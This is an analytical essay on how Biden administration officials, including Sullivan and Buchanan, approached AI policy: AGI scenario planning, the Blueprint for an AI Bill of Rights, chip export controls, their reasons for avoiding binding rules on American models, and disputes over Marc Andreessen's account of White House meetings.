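Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started a scenario-planning process to prepare for AGI's possible arrival (*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, August 2025). If he did, the White House took powerful AI more seriously than the chip rules alone suggest. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, from OSTP, and from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, "playing them against each other" to see how the race might go. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not reveal how the exercises ended.

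The Verge also dated the exercise to 2022 when it interviewed Sullivan in January 2026, but this is not independent confirmation, because the interviewer had read his comments to TIME and asked about them. Her description differs slightly from TIME's, which presents the possible arrival of AGI as the purpose of the process. She says the subject was an AI arms race between the two countries, with outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even" AGI. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so it is unclear how much time the officials spent on AGI.

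Sullivan told The Verge that the scenarios had assumed the export controls would continue and had not considered that the government might roll them back, as Trump has since begun to do. He called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". This new detail helps date the scenarios. The government began restricting sales of AI chips to China only in the late summer of 2022, and announced the general rule in October. Scenarios that took these controls for granted probably came after that, unless the planners were assuming a policy they expected to adopt soon.

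The simplest explanation is that the process began in 2022 and continued for some time, which fits TIME's reporting. Sullivan didn't say which month it started. If the first meeting was in December, it came after ChatGPT and may have been a response to it. TIME reported that Sullivan grew more worried while in office that AI could go catastrophically wrong, so the later meetings may have dealt with AGI more than the early ones did. The term "AGI" had also become much more common in Washington by 2025, and Sullivan may have applied it to discussions that had a different name at the time.

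Invitations, agendas or the recollection of one official from the six bodies that attended could confirm the date without revealing anything secret. So far, only Sullivan has described the exercise publicly. He describes preparation for a race between two countries. The exercise may have covered whether American models were safe, but he hasn't mentioned any resulting decision about American companies.

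### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP's effort began from different worries. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote in the launch statement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that the Blueprint set out five protections everyone in America should have. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should not abuse people's data. People should know when such a system affects them and why it reached its result, and be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate.

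The statement's examples were harms that people had already suffered. Older Americans had lost health benefits because of a change to an algorithm. Video surveillance software had wrongly flagged a student for cheating, police had arrested fathers after mistaken facial recognition, and a program had underestimated Black patients' need for kidney transplants. None of these harms required a frontier model, and a simple spreadsheet formula could cause some of them.

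Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worked at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022. He described its aim as protecting Americans and making sure technology reinforces the country's highest values (Brown University, 2022, *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people in an age of artificial intelligence*). On a podcast the week after publication, he put the principles more bluntly, starting with the idea that technology should work (Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

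He also explained why the Blueprint refers to "automated systems" more than to AI. What people meant by AI in October 2022, he said, "could change by November, 2022". He was making a general point about how quickly technical labels go out of date, but ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year. The broad wording meant that the Blueprint could apply to chatbots released later. Its first principle called for testing systems before they went into use, and nine months after the Blueprint was published, the companies promised to do this for their new models.

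Nelson helped to announce the idea in an article in October 2021, and OSTP took another year to publish the result. According to Venkatasubramanian, his team held public discussions, asked for written comments on biometric technology such as facial recognition, and met companies, researchers and a group of high-school activists. They also had to consult agencies across the government, each with its own legal powers and its own programmes to protect. He interpreted outsiders' impatience as excitement.

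*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* gives a less positive account, in which the draft took months to get through White House approval and came out "after much delay". Some of the resistance may have been about tone. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that colleagues initially asked why the team was being so negative about technology. He compared the proposed protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster because they make driving safer.

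The final text was less strict with law enforcement than with other fields, which alarmed advocates who considered police use of facial recognition one of the worst problems. Venkatasubramanian named law enforcement as an area with many known concerns and very little governance. He didn't say whether the police exception was a concession made to reach agreement within the government, although that would fit his description of the process.

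Above all, nobody had to obey the Blueprint. It offered a checklist for companies, questions for parents to ask schools, and ideas for lawmakers. The launch statement called the federal actions announced with it "only a down payment". Alex Engler, a researcher at the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, gave Hendrix an example of what was missing. The federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination could act against an employer who used a biased hiring program, but not against the company that made it. A White House document could not change that without new legislation.

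Nelson's actions after she left government are the clearest sign that she thought the Blueprint needed more force. She joined the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and by April 2023 was pressing for an executive order, as Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023) reported. In a report, the Center for American Progress (2023) called on Biden to issue one immediately to put the Blueprint into effect. It also proposed requiring agencies and their contractors to assess the AI tools they used against a federal guide to managing risk. That guide, which government scientists had been drafting during 2022, was also voluntary.

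The Blueprint did have some influence. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination reappeared almost word for word in later White House policy, according to *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article* (2023), from the CCC, a body that represents computing researchers. But by the time Nelson was asking for an order, the president had already seen ChatGPT, and public concern about chatbots gave the idea much more support than the year of consultation had.

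### The missing rules for American models

The people who worked on the chip controls and those who worked on the Blueprint can each plausibly claim to have started the Biden administration's work on AI. Buchanan starts with the chip controls, while Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered on its promises* says the administration's approach to governing AI began with the Blueprint. The two policies had separate aims, so the starting point depends on what counts as AI policy. The chip controls restricted China's access to computing power, and the Blueprint was meant to protect Americans from faulty algorithms.

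Neither policy dealt with dangerous abilities in the most powerful American models. In October 2022, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could train a much larger system without telling the government, store it with whatever security the company liked, and release it without any particular test. The Blueprint recommended testing, but it focused mainly on systems that make decisions about individuals. The chip controls could make it harder for China to build a dangerous model, but they did not cover models built in the United States.

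For Buchanan's group, this omission needs some explaining. If the scaling laws meant that more computing power would make Chinese AI much more capable, they meant the same for American AI, and American companies had far more computing power. Part of the reason is probably the group's position in the government. They worked for the national security adviser, who had a strong say over exports but little authority over domestic industry. Buchanan said he had more control after he moved to the domestic side of the White House. His broader defence of limited regulation is a separate matter. Even so, because he believed in 2021 that AI would keep improving, he cannot say, as some of his colleagues can, that the models' later abilities surprised him.

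### Did everything come back to China?

A report from the end of the administration suggests a simpler explanation, that officials cared about little except China. In January 2025, three days before leaving office, Sullivan phoned Axios to warn about the stakes of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that, whatever Biden's senior officials had told the public, every background conversation with them "came back to China". The officials had voiced concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they had "basically" said that nothing except China mattered.

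The column deserves some weight because it describes many conversations, and because officials often speak more frankly when they are anonymous. It also fits the chip controls, which were the strongest action the administration took on AI before ChatGPT. But the controls are poor evidence that officials' private motives differed from their public ones, because the Commerce Department named China as the reason throughout the rule, and Sullivan had been giving speeches about Chinese technology since 2021.

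There are good reasons not to take the report literally. The writers didn't name the officials, date the conversations or quote them, and the word "basically" suggests they were summarising what they heard. In the same column, Sullivan himself warned of lethal weapons in many hands, lost jobs and an avalanche of misinformation. By that January, officials also had a reason to emphasise China. Trump's team disliked much of Biden's AI policy but shared his concern about Chinese competition, so the policy was more likely to survive if officials presented it as a way to beat China.

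The Blueprint is the strongest evidence against the report. OSTP spent a year on a document about benefits, policing, hiring and health care, which a government that thought only about China would have had no reason to write. Competition with China also doesn't explain why the later executive order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights. According to Politico Magazine's profile of Reed, the national security staff focused on China and Russia in 2023, while economic officials worried about burdening American companies.

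The column is more believable as an account of the national security staff, or of the most senior officials when they had to choose between goals. The policies of 2022 support that narrower reading. Officials worried about China wrote a binding rule with penalties and, citing an urgent need, skipped the usual period for public comment before it took effect. To address concerns about Americans' rights, they consulted for a year and published advice. They did so partly because Congress had given presidents broad power over exports and very little over algorithms. But the White House had not asked Congress for new powers over the most capable American models, and before ChatGPT hardly anyone in Washington was pressing it to.

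## How do the officials justify not having done more?

The officials mostly say that it was too early to know which rules would help, that the government had little power over AI companies, and that they left the next administration chip controls and new institutions. The first reason is the strongest, and an official could consistently believe it while being sure that AI would soon become very powerful. But it doesn't explain why the White House seems never to have publicly asked Congress for the power to require safety tests or stop a dangerous release, or why officials said so little about AGI in public before they left office.

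### Klein's question

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left the White House, The New York Times published Ezra Klein's podcast interview with him, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Klein, a columnist, already believed that AGI was close and would matter enormously. His frustration with Buchanan's answers is more significant because he wasn't speaking for the AI companies or for people who think AI is hype.

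Klein said people kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away, but gave hazy answers when he asked what to do about it. By Buchanan's own account, Klein said, the administration had done very little to hold the technology back, almost everything was voluntary, and it had asked companies only to share safety data. He wondered whether the policy debate was "about anything" apart from tone. He suggested that policymakers might not be thinking creatively enough, or that it might simply be too soon to act. Either way, he wanted Buchanan to explain how the conversation could be so calm if the technology was so transformative and so close.

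Klein exaggerated a little. The order's reporting duty had legal force, and he made an exception for the chip controls. A week before leaving office, the administration also issued a binding rule on "AI diffusion", which limited other countries' access to advanced chips. In *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen called the rule the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022. But the export rules dealt with what foreigners could get, and Klein was right that American companies could build and release almost anything they liked.

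Buchanan said policymakers need "intellectual humility" and should understand what an action will do before they take it. He said it was consistent to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that powerful AI was coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for the chip controls, which he thought were clearly good and bought time. He also said the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute to help its successors, because the technology "was not going to arrive during our time in office".

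Buchanan has since told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, which would have to obey any stricter rules. He volunteered this, and he had defended a light approach while still in government, so advising them probably didn't shape his answers to Klein.

### Five kinds of reason

The reasons that Buchanan and his former colleagues have given cover different parts of the four years.

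| Reason | Who has given it | What it could excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Few people saw it coming | Reed, speaking of most of his colleagues | Inaction before ChatGPT |
| It was too early to know which rules would help | Buchanan and Sullivan | The lack of limits on American models |
| The government lacked the legal power | Buchanan and Zients | Reliance on companies' promises |
| Other crises took up officials' time | Nobody directly | A slow start in 2021 and 2022 |
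| The next administration could build on what they left | Buchanan | Business unfinished in January 2025 |

Surprise is a good excuse for Reed, who was a deputy chief of staff in 2021 and can't fairly be blamed for failing to regulate chatbots that didn't yet exist. It doesn't excuse Sullivan, who says he was planning for AGI in 2022, or Buchanan, who had published his theory of computing power in 2020. It also doesn't apply to the two years after ChatGPT's release, when the White House made most of the choices Klein was asking about.

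Buchanan listed COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine to ChinaTalk only to praise Sullivan for hearing his group out despite them. These crises would be a reasonable excuse for not doing more in the earlier period, since a decision that divides several departments usually needs some of the national security adviser's limited time. They may also help explain why the chip controls took so long. But the same overstretched officials finished those controls in the eighth month of the war in Ukraine, and the crises don't explain why the White House used its limited time on Chinese computing power and none of it on the security of American models.

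### Too early to write the rules

In his August 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan gave a fuller version of Buchanan's argument about humility. He said it was very difficult to be confident about the right rules and standards for AI, because nobody knew where the technology was going or when it would get there. He wanted the government to develop tools that Congress or the president could use when necessary, rather than dictate rules now. Washington would decide when to use those tools through discussion with Silicon Valley and the rest of the country.

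Regulators have often had reason to regret acting on a poor understanding of a technology. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The ban, which lasted for decades, restricted speed rather than noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter aircraft. The Biden administration's first chip controls are another example, as Nvidia soon found a way around them.

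The administration expressed this humility while still in office. In September 2024 Biden told the United Nations General Assembly that nobody had all the answers about how AI would develop. Buchanan later called that speech probably the best statement of the president's views on AI in an international setting.

But uncertainty is a much better reason to avoid expensive rules than cheap ones. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the order's reporting rule imposed very little on companies, citing one chief executive's estimate that complying took a company about one employee-day per year. He was probably right, but the administration could have demanded a great deal more before it risked doing serious damage. For example, it could have sought a law requiring the companies to test new models and protect their weights. They had already promised to do both, so officials would not have had to guess whether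 such work was possible.

Buchanan has also given a good argument against relying on companies' promises. He told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is managing "tail risks", unlikely but very harmful events that affect everyone but that nobody else may have an incentive to address. AI's tail risks include bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If companies lack the incentive to address these risks, voluntary measures are least reliable against them.

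He made a different case for the light approach in CSIS's *International AI Policy*, an interview with Allen in December 2024, six weeks before the term ended. He argued that safety lets a technology advance faster. His example was the early railways, which he said had many accidents until companies and the government worked together on standards, after which trains ran faster and accidents fell. He said such standards were "usually non-regulatory". The railways are an awkward example, because in 1893 Congress required them by law to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, which many companies had been slow to install even though the equipment saved workers' lives.

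### Setting existential risk aside

Sullivan gave The Cognitive Revolution a more personal reason for concentrating on nearer dangers. He said he thinks in concrete, linear terms and has trouble with large abstractions, such as AI systems that keep improving themselves. He prefers to identify a particular risk, ask whether the government can reduce it, and decide on that basis whether the government should act. He found existential questions "too imponderable" for this method, because people could tell either a very good or a very bad story about superintelligence.

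He said he was not dismissing these questions but felt less equipped to answer them than questions about cyberattacks or lost jobs. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI developers set off a very rapid increase in AI's abilities within a few years. He shared it widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others were more doubtful.

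His better argument was that work on immediate problems would "build muscles" for the harder ones. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the government needs access to it before release, outside experts and a secure place to work. It needs much the same to test whether a model can deceive its users or copy itself. The companies' July 2023 commitments had already listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying together as things to test for, so an agency that learned to test for one could have moved on to the others.

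The show's host, Nathan Labenz, replied that this depended on how much time was left. If *AI 2027* was right, the government might have only two or three years to practise. Sullivan said he would recommend the same work even in that case, because it would leave the country better prepared. That may be true, but it would be a poor reason to do nothing else. Labenz observed in his introduction that the usual policy tools are of little use in the most extreme cases, where good leadership might matter most.

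After the recording, according to Labenz, Sullivan advised people who worry about AI to describe their worst scenarios as concretely as possible, so that those in power would have clear threats to consider and plans for dealing with them. This is useful advice for campaigners, but Sullivan himself had been able to ask the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories for that kind of analysis for four years. The AI scenarios he did commission dealt, by his account, with a race against China.

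Sullivan was describing his thinking in 2025, not explaining a decision he made in office. Harris gave a different reason for focusing on nearer harms in a speech in London on 1 November 2023. She acknowledged that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons that endangered humanity's existence, but asked her audience to consider that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is also existential for an older person. She was arguing that people already suffering harm deserved attention, whereas Sullivan argued that their problems were easier to solve. The speech shows that the administration did favour addressing nearer harms in 2023, but not that it did so for Sullivan's reason.

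### How little power did the government have?

Buchanan told CSIS that the government had "very little control" over what frontier AI companies released because private companies, rather than the government, had paid for the technology. The Defense Department had funded many earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet, so officials understood them and could shape them. Allen said that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy for AI in 2025, almost half the defence budget. Companies with that much money had much less need to accept conditions from a government customer.

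But Buchanan did not seem to want more control. He called it "a wonderful thing" that private industry had taken on this work, described the administration's approach as "a light touch" with "no AI regulation", and said the AI Safety Institute was "totally non-regulatory". These remarks suggest that the administration relied on voluntary measures partly because it liked them. Trump had won the election and promised to revoke the order, though, and Buchanan was trying to persuade the new team to keep the Institute. He might have complained more about his lack of power to a different audience.

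The government also had a stronger tool than the ones officials usually mention. Chris McGuire, who worked with Buchanan on the chip controls, said in a later ChinaTalk episode that the Commerce Department regulated exports of AI models under Biden. The Trump administration stopped enforcing those controls but later sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models. The restriction could apply even to foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export.

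Biden's officials applied export controls to models only in the diffusion rule, published in their last week in office. They had good reasons to be careful, because export law lets the government decide who may receive a model but not how its developer must test it, and because AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Still, a company that needed a licence for its foreign staff or customers would have had a strong reason to cooperate on safety.

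### What the White House asked of Congress

If a lack of legal power was the main obstacle, the White House could have asked for more power. Its speeches, statements and budget contain several requests.

| Date | Request |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | Harris promises to support new legislation on AI, without naming a bill |
| July 2023 | Zients wants authority to hire experts and hold companies accountable |
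| 30 October 2023 | Biden calls for a data privacy law, especially to protect children |
| 1 November 2023 | Harris says in London that legislation should strengthen AI safety without stifling innovation |
| 7 March 2024 | Biden asks in his State of the Union address for a law on children's privacy online and a ban on AI voice impersonation |
| 11 March 2024 | Biden's budget includes $65 million for AI work at the Commerce Department, including the AI Safety Institute |

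The specific requests were for money, privacy and a ban on faked voices. They match the dangers that Reed and others say alarmed the president, and the money would have helped the Institute test models that companies chose to share. None of the requests would have allowed the government to require a test or delay a release. Zients spoke of holding companies accountable, which could have included such powers, but he didn't specify them, and the White House does not appear to have published a bill that did.

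The White House doesn't seem to have publicly backed either of two plans from senators to regulate advanced AI. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body should license the developers of the most advanced models. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators outlined federal oversight of models that might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

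The administration may have had good tactical reasons not to propose a bill. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, which had let the privacy bill die even when Democrats were in charge. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running his own bipartisan discussions on AI, and Biden met him and three other senators the day after signing the order. A bill from the president might have made AI a partisan issue when the parties still largely agreed on it. Officials may also have asked for stronger powers in private, though none has described doing so.

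Sullivan thinks asking Congress to act would have achieved little. He told The Cognitive Revolution that on complex subjects Congress "really only tends to react when there are real world impacts". These could be a catastrophe, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to the Patriot Act, or an accumulation of smaller shocks, such as job losses in important industries. He regretted this, because it meant the government would always be catching up.

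However, Congress can act on a warning before any harm occurs when the administration presses for action. In April 2024 it passed a law to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, mainly because of what China might do with Americans' data and with the app's influence over them. Lawmakers had received classified briefings, and the White House supported the bill. The case for the TikTok law was easier to make, though, since it concerned one foreign-owned company.

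California's legislature also acted before any disaster, passing a bill in August 2024 that required the developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His veto supports what Buchanan and Sullivan have said about how hard it is to choose a rule, but not the claim that legislators won't consider one until people have been hurt.

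Even if Sullivan was right about Congress, his example of the Patriot Act is a reason to prepare a bill in advance. He said the act was partly good and partly bad. Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks, when few members had time to study it. Officials who expected a similar rush after an AI disaster could have had a carefully written bill ready.

### Time bought and foundations laid

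Buchanan's claim that the chip controls bought time depends on how far behind China would have been without them. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, another member of Buchanan's original group, agreed with the host that China would be much further ahead without the controls. They discussed the possibility that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have overtaken Intel by now. But Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, argued that the restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as contained it.

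Both could be right, if the controls left China with fewer chips now and a stronger chip industry later. Labenz suggested something like this to Sullivan, saying he expected the controls to limit Chinese AI for a few years but was less sure about the period after 2030, because he didn't doubt that China could build a chip industry. On that view, the controls make most sense to people who expect very powerful AI soon, and those people also have the most reason to ask what the United States did with the extra time.

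Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if the country doesn't use the time, "we get zero points", rather than a B-plus for having built a lead and lost it. He mainly discussed using it to bring AI into military and intelligence work, and to produce more electricity. These would help the United States stay ahead, but they wouldn't make its models safer. A lead over China could in principle give American companies more time for testing, but they were also racing each other. Without a rule that applied to all of them, each had good reason to spend the extra time on a more powerful model.

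*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further and argues that the government under both Biden and Trump acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms. Buchanan's own account partly supports this. He told CSIS that in September 2024 Zients, Sullivan and the director of the National Economic Council met AI executives, chip companies and electricity suppliers to find out what was slowing the construction of data centres. The government then worked to process permits faster. "Chief enabler" is too one-sided a description of the Biden administration, which also gave agencies instructions on AI in hiring, housing and health care, but it fits Buchanan's view that safety and acceleration go together.

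The institutions are better evidence that the administration prepared. The AI Safety Institute had recruited Paul Christiano, who helped invent some of the basic techniques for training modern AI systems, and it could consult government biologists whose knowledge the companies lacked. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were letting it examine models before release, and ten governments had met in San Francisco to coordinate the work of similar institutes. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had also hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to make the government better able to deal with AI.

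Much of this depended on the next president's willingness to keep it. No law required the Institute to exist, and companies could stop cooperating with it at any time. Months before the election, the Republican platform had promised to revoke the order. When Allen raised this, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity", which was reasonable for the chip controls and the National Security Memorandum but too optimistic for the order.

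The officials' argument that powerful AI would arrive only after they had left office is also weak because they could make it only once they knew they had lost the election. Biden was running for a second term until July 2024, and that term would have lasted until January 2029. When officials chose voluntary commitments in 2023, they had good reason to hope that they would still be in government in 2027 and 2028, the years for which Buchanan said nobody needed a 14-point plan. He acknowledged to Klein that the "new team" might have been "us or someone else".

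### Confident of the trend, unsure of the remedy

Some readers of the interview thought Buchanan's actions were inconsistent with his beliefs. On a forum about the dangers of advanced AI, one reader argued that an official who truly expected AGI would want to nationalise or ban its development at once, and that anyone who asked for less had not understood how serious the situation was. The reader doubted the companies' forecasts but thought even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action.

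This moves too quickly from the size of a danger to a particular remedy. Suppose that powerful AI arrives soon with probability *p* and, if badly managed, does an amount of harm *L*. A rule costs *C* and prevents a share *r* of the harm, where *r* is negative if the rule makes matters worse. The rule is worth adopting if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The scaling laws gave Buchanan good reason to think *p* was high, but no evidence about *r*. Nationalisation might have made AI safer, but it might also have driven away the best researchers, or given control of the technology to a government that, as Buchanan told ChinaTalk, couldn't make AI tools available on its own office computers for nearly all of his time there.

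So an official could be confident of the trend but unsure of the remedy, and should then want to find out more. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 10, in any units, and officials think a rule is equally likely to prevent a tenth of the harm or to add a tenth. On average the rule does no good, so they shouldn't adopt it. But a study that showed which effect the rule has would be worth 20 to them before they knew the result, because half the time they would learn that the rule prevents harm and gain 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 by adopting it. If *p* were only 0.05, the study would be worth nothing, because even a rule that prevented a tenth of the harm would save only 5, which is less than *C*.

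Being convinced early is therefore a reason to do more research, drafting and planning, even if it isn't a reason to pass a law at once. The administration did some of this. Besides the Institute and the new staff, it set up a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and began talks with China on the risks of AI. But the record contains nothing like the ready-made tools that Sullivan recommended in 2025. Officials could have drafted a bill that took effect only if tests showed, for example, that a model gave real help to someone making a pathogen. They could have done this without knowing when such a model would appear.

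Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government had only begun to consider how AI should change the way intelligence agencies work, because "the tech wasn't there in '23 and '24". He added that "you can only skate to where the puck is going". People usually use that phrase to recommend acting early, as the believers in scaling laws had done with chips.

Others have found the officials' uncertainty easier to accept. Labenz, who takes existential risk more seriously than Sullivan does, agreed with him that trying to write a long list of rules in 2025 would have been a mistake, though he was interested in proposals for more flexible regulation. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein, responded to the interview in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. His title suggests that the difficulty went well beyond one administration. Lee noted that many people wanted policymakers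 to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean.

In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought Klein was too certain that it would come soon. A lower estimate of that probability would make the administration's caution easier to defend, but it doesn't help Buchanan, who was himself saying that AGI was coming soon.

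Buchanan's public warnings came late. In his CSIS interview in December 2024, he spoke about general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion", and three months later he discussed AGI with Klein at length. Biden had often said that AI would bring rapid change, but his description of it as perhaps the most consequential technology of all time came in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. Officials could have told the public, without a new law or a settled view of the right remedy, that some of them expected AGI within a few years. They may have feared causing alarm or seeming to promote the companies, but neither Buchanan nor Sullivan gave such a reason when explaining why the administration had not done more.

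## Who disputes the officials' accounts, and how have they replied?

Critics in the technology industry and the Republican Party have challenged the officials' accounts in three ways. The investor Marc Andreessen says officials told him they would confine AI to a few large companies. Senator Ted Cruz says outside funders shaped the policy by supplying staff to work on it, and Vice President JD Vance says too much worry about safety held the technology back. The officials have answered all three challenges, though not always directly. Published documents count against Andreessen's account, but they can't settle what somebody said to him in private. Funding records show where some of the staff came from, but they don't show that a donor told them what to do.

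### What Andreessen says he heard

Andreessen helped create the first widely used web browser and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. The two men met officials in Washington in May 2024, and on at least four occasions Andreessen has described what they heard.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz first gave their account in July 2024, on a podcast they recorded to explain why they were endorsing Trump. According to Fortune (2024), they said they had told officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. In what Andreessen called a "verbatim" account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, could do so again, and would classify any mathematics that seemed to be "leading in a bad direction". He also said that Biden's executive order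 would create an "OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil producers' cartel.

He gave the podcaster Joe Rogan a fuller account that November. According to quotations in the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said officials had warned him not to start AI companies because they wouldn't let such companies succeed. He said they told him there would be "two or three companies and we're just gonna control them". In December he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying" and that officials meant to wrap the chosen companies in a "government cocoon".

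The fourth version comes from a New York Times interview in January 2025, and Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* includes it at length. Andreessen said that "very senior people in the White House" had described this as the plan for Biden's second term. The remark about physics was milder in this version, in which the government would classify mathematics or AI only if it needed to.

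These versions agree on the main point but differ in important ways. They word the physics remark differently, so at least one of them isn't verbatim. In July 2024 Andreessen also wondered whether officials were creating a cartel through ignorance or on purpose, which is a strange question if they had told him two months earlier that they would allow only two or three companies. However, the podcast ran for 90 minutes and Fortune quoted only parts of it, so he may have told the whole story there too. In July he called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw", but in November he answered "You go endorse Donald Trump!" when Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting.

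Andreessen had a low opinion of the government's intentions well before May 2024. In June 2023 he published an essay arguing against AI regulation. The following month, Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that officials hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, but that the "exact same person" would talk very differently once he mentioned China. This lends some independent support to the Axios report that officials' private conversations came back to China. It also means that he went into the 2024 meetings expecting hostility and may have heard it in ambiguous remarks.

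### Sullivan, Buchanan and Altman respond

Sullivan gave his side to Axios three days before he left office. He recalled Andreessen arguing that a national security adviser should think about opportunities as well as dangers, and should want AI applications around the world to run on American technology rather than another country's. Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point". The columnists wrote that the conversation he described had "struck a very different tone" from Andreessen's account.

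But Sullivan was recalling what Andreessen had told him, not what he or his colleagues replied, and he didn't date the conversation. Another official could have made the remarks about two or three companies, perhaps at another meeting. Andreessen didn't name the speaker in any of the four versions, so it is hard for any particular official to deny making the remarks.

Buchanan had a better opportunity to deny them. Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, played him a recording of Andreessen's story and asked whether he had been part of that conversation. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether the description was accurate, Buchanan said Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. Buchanan then talked about the administration's record. He didn't say that nobody had talked of banning start-ups in his presence, though that denial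 would have been a much stronger reply. He may have wanted to keep the meeting private, or he may not have trusted his memory of it.

The firmest denial came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Weiss that he didn't think Andreessen's claim was true and didn't know what Andreessen was referring to, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody there had proposed limiting AI to a few companies that would do as they were told.

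Altman had an obvious reason to say this, because OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. But he had just promised $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and he told Weiss that he doubted the Biden administration was competent enough for such a scheme, so he had little reason to defend its officials. His evidence is useful, but it covers only the meetings he attended.

### The documents on competition and open models

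Buchanan mainly replied that the administration's record shows it wanted competition. He cited a section of Executive Order 14110, a budget office memo directing agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of suppliers, and parts of the CHIPS and Science Act. The executive order also set up a pilot programme to give researchers and smaller companies access to computing power.

In January 2024, four months before Andreessen's visit, the White House (2024) published a summary of a meeting on competition in AI led by Lael Brainard, the president's national economic adviser. The guests discussed how few companies controlled the supply of chips, computing power and data, and whether the government should scrutinize partnerships between AI companies more closely. Officials from the National Security Council, OSTP and the two agencies that enforce competition law attended. Most of the guests came from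 law schools and campaign groups, several of which oppose monopolies. An administration planning a cartel would have had little reason to invite them. But the meeting was a listening session that didn't commit the government to any action, and no AI start-ups were on the guest list.

Andreessen and Buchanan give different accounts of the government's position on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or change them. Andreessen says officials told him that the days of releasing code on the internet were over. Buchanan told Klein that the administration had asked the public for comments on open-weight models, and that its report, published in about July 2024, found no evidence yet to justify restricting them.

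This is the best documentary evidence against Andreessen, because the government publicly took the opposite position within about two months of his meetings. It isn't conclusive, because the report said officials should keep watching as the technology improved, and Andreessen was describing a plan for a second term that never came. No public document contains such a plan, but if officials were still discussing one, they might not have put it in a public document.

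Andreessen's fear of the executive order itself was exaggerated. Fortune described him and Horowitz as alarmed that it would regulate who could operate supercomputers, but the order required owners of the largest clusters to report them, not to ask permission. The first publicly known model to cross the order's main computing threshold came from xAI, which Andreessen's firm had backed, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). xAI was already one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, not the kind of small start-up he said he was defending.

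Klein offered an explanation in which both sides could be honest. He had heard some people who work on AI safety, though not necessarily Biden's officials, say that when the largest models become powerful enough, the government will have to regulate their developers and stop the weights from circulating freely. If an official speculated along these lines in May 2024, a start-up investor could have mistaken it for a decision.

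Buchanan's beliefs could have caused a similar misunderstanding. He told Klein that the scaling laws favour big companies, although he thought the administration had resisted this. A listener may remember a prediction that only two or three companies will be able to compete as a threat to permit only two or three. This is a plausible explanation for that part of Andreessen's story, but a less plausible one for the blunt advice not to fund start-ups. Either an official gave that advice or Andreessen has embellished it.

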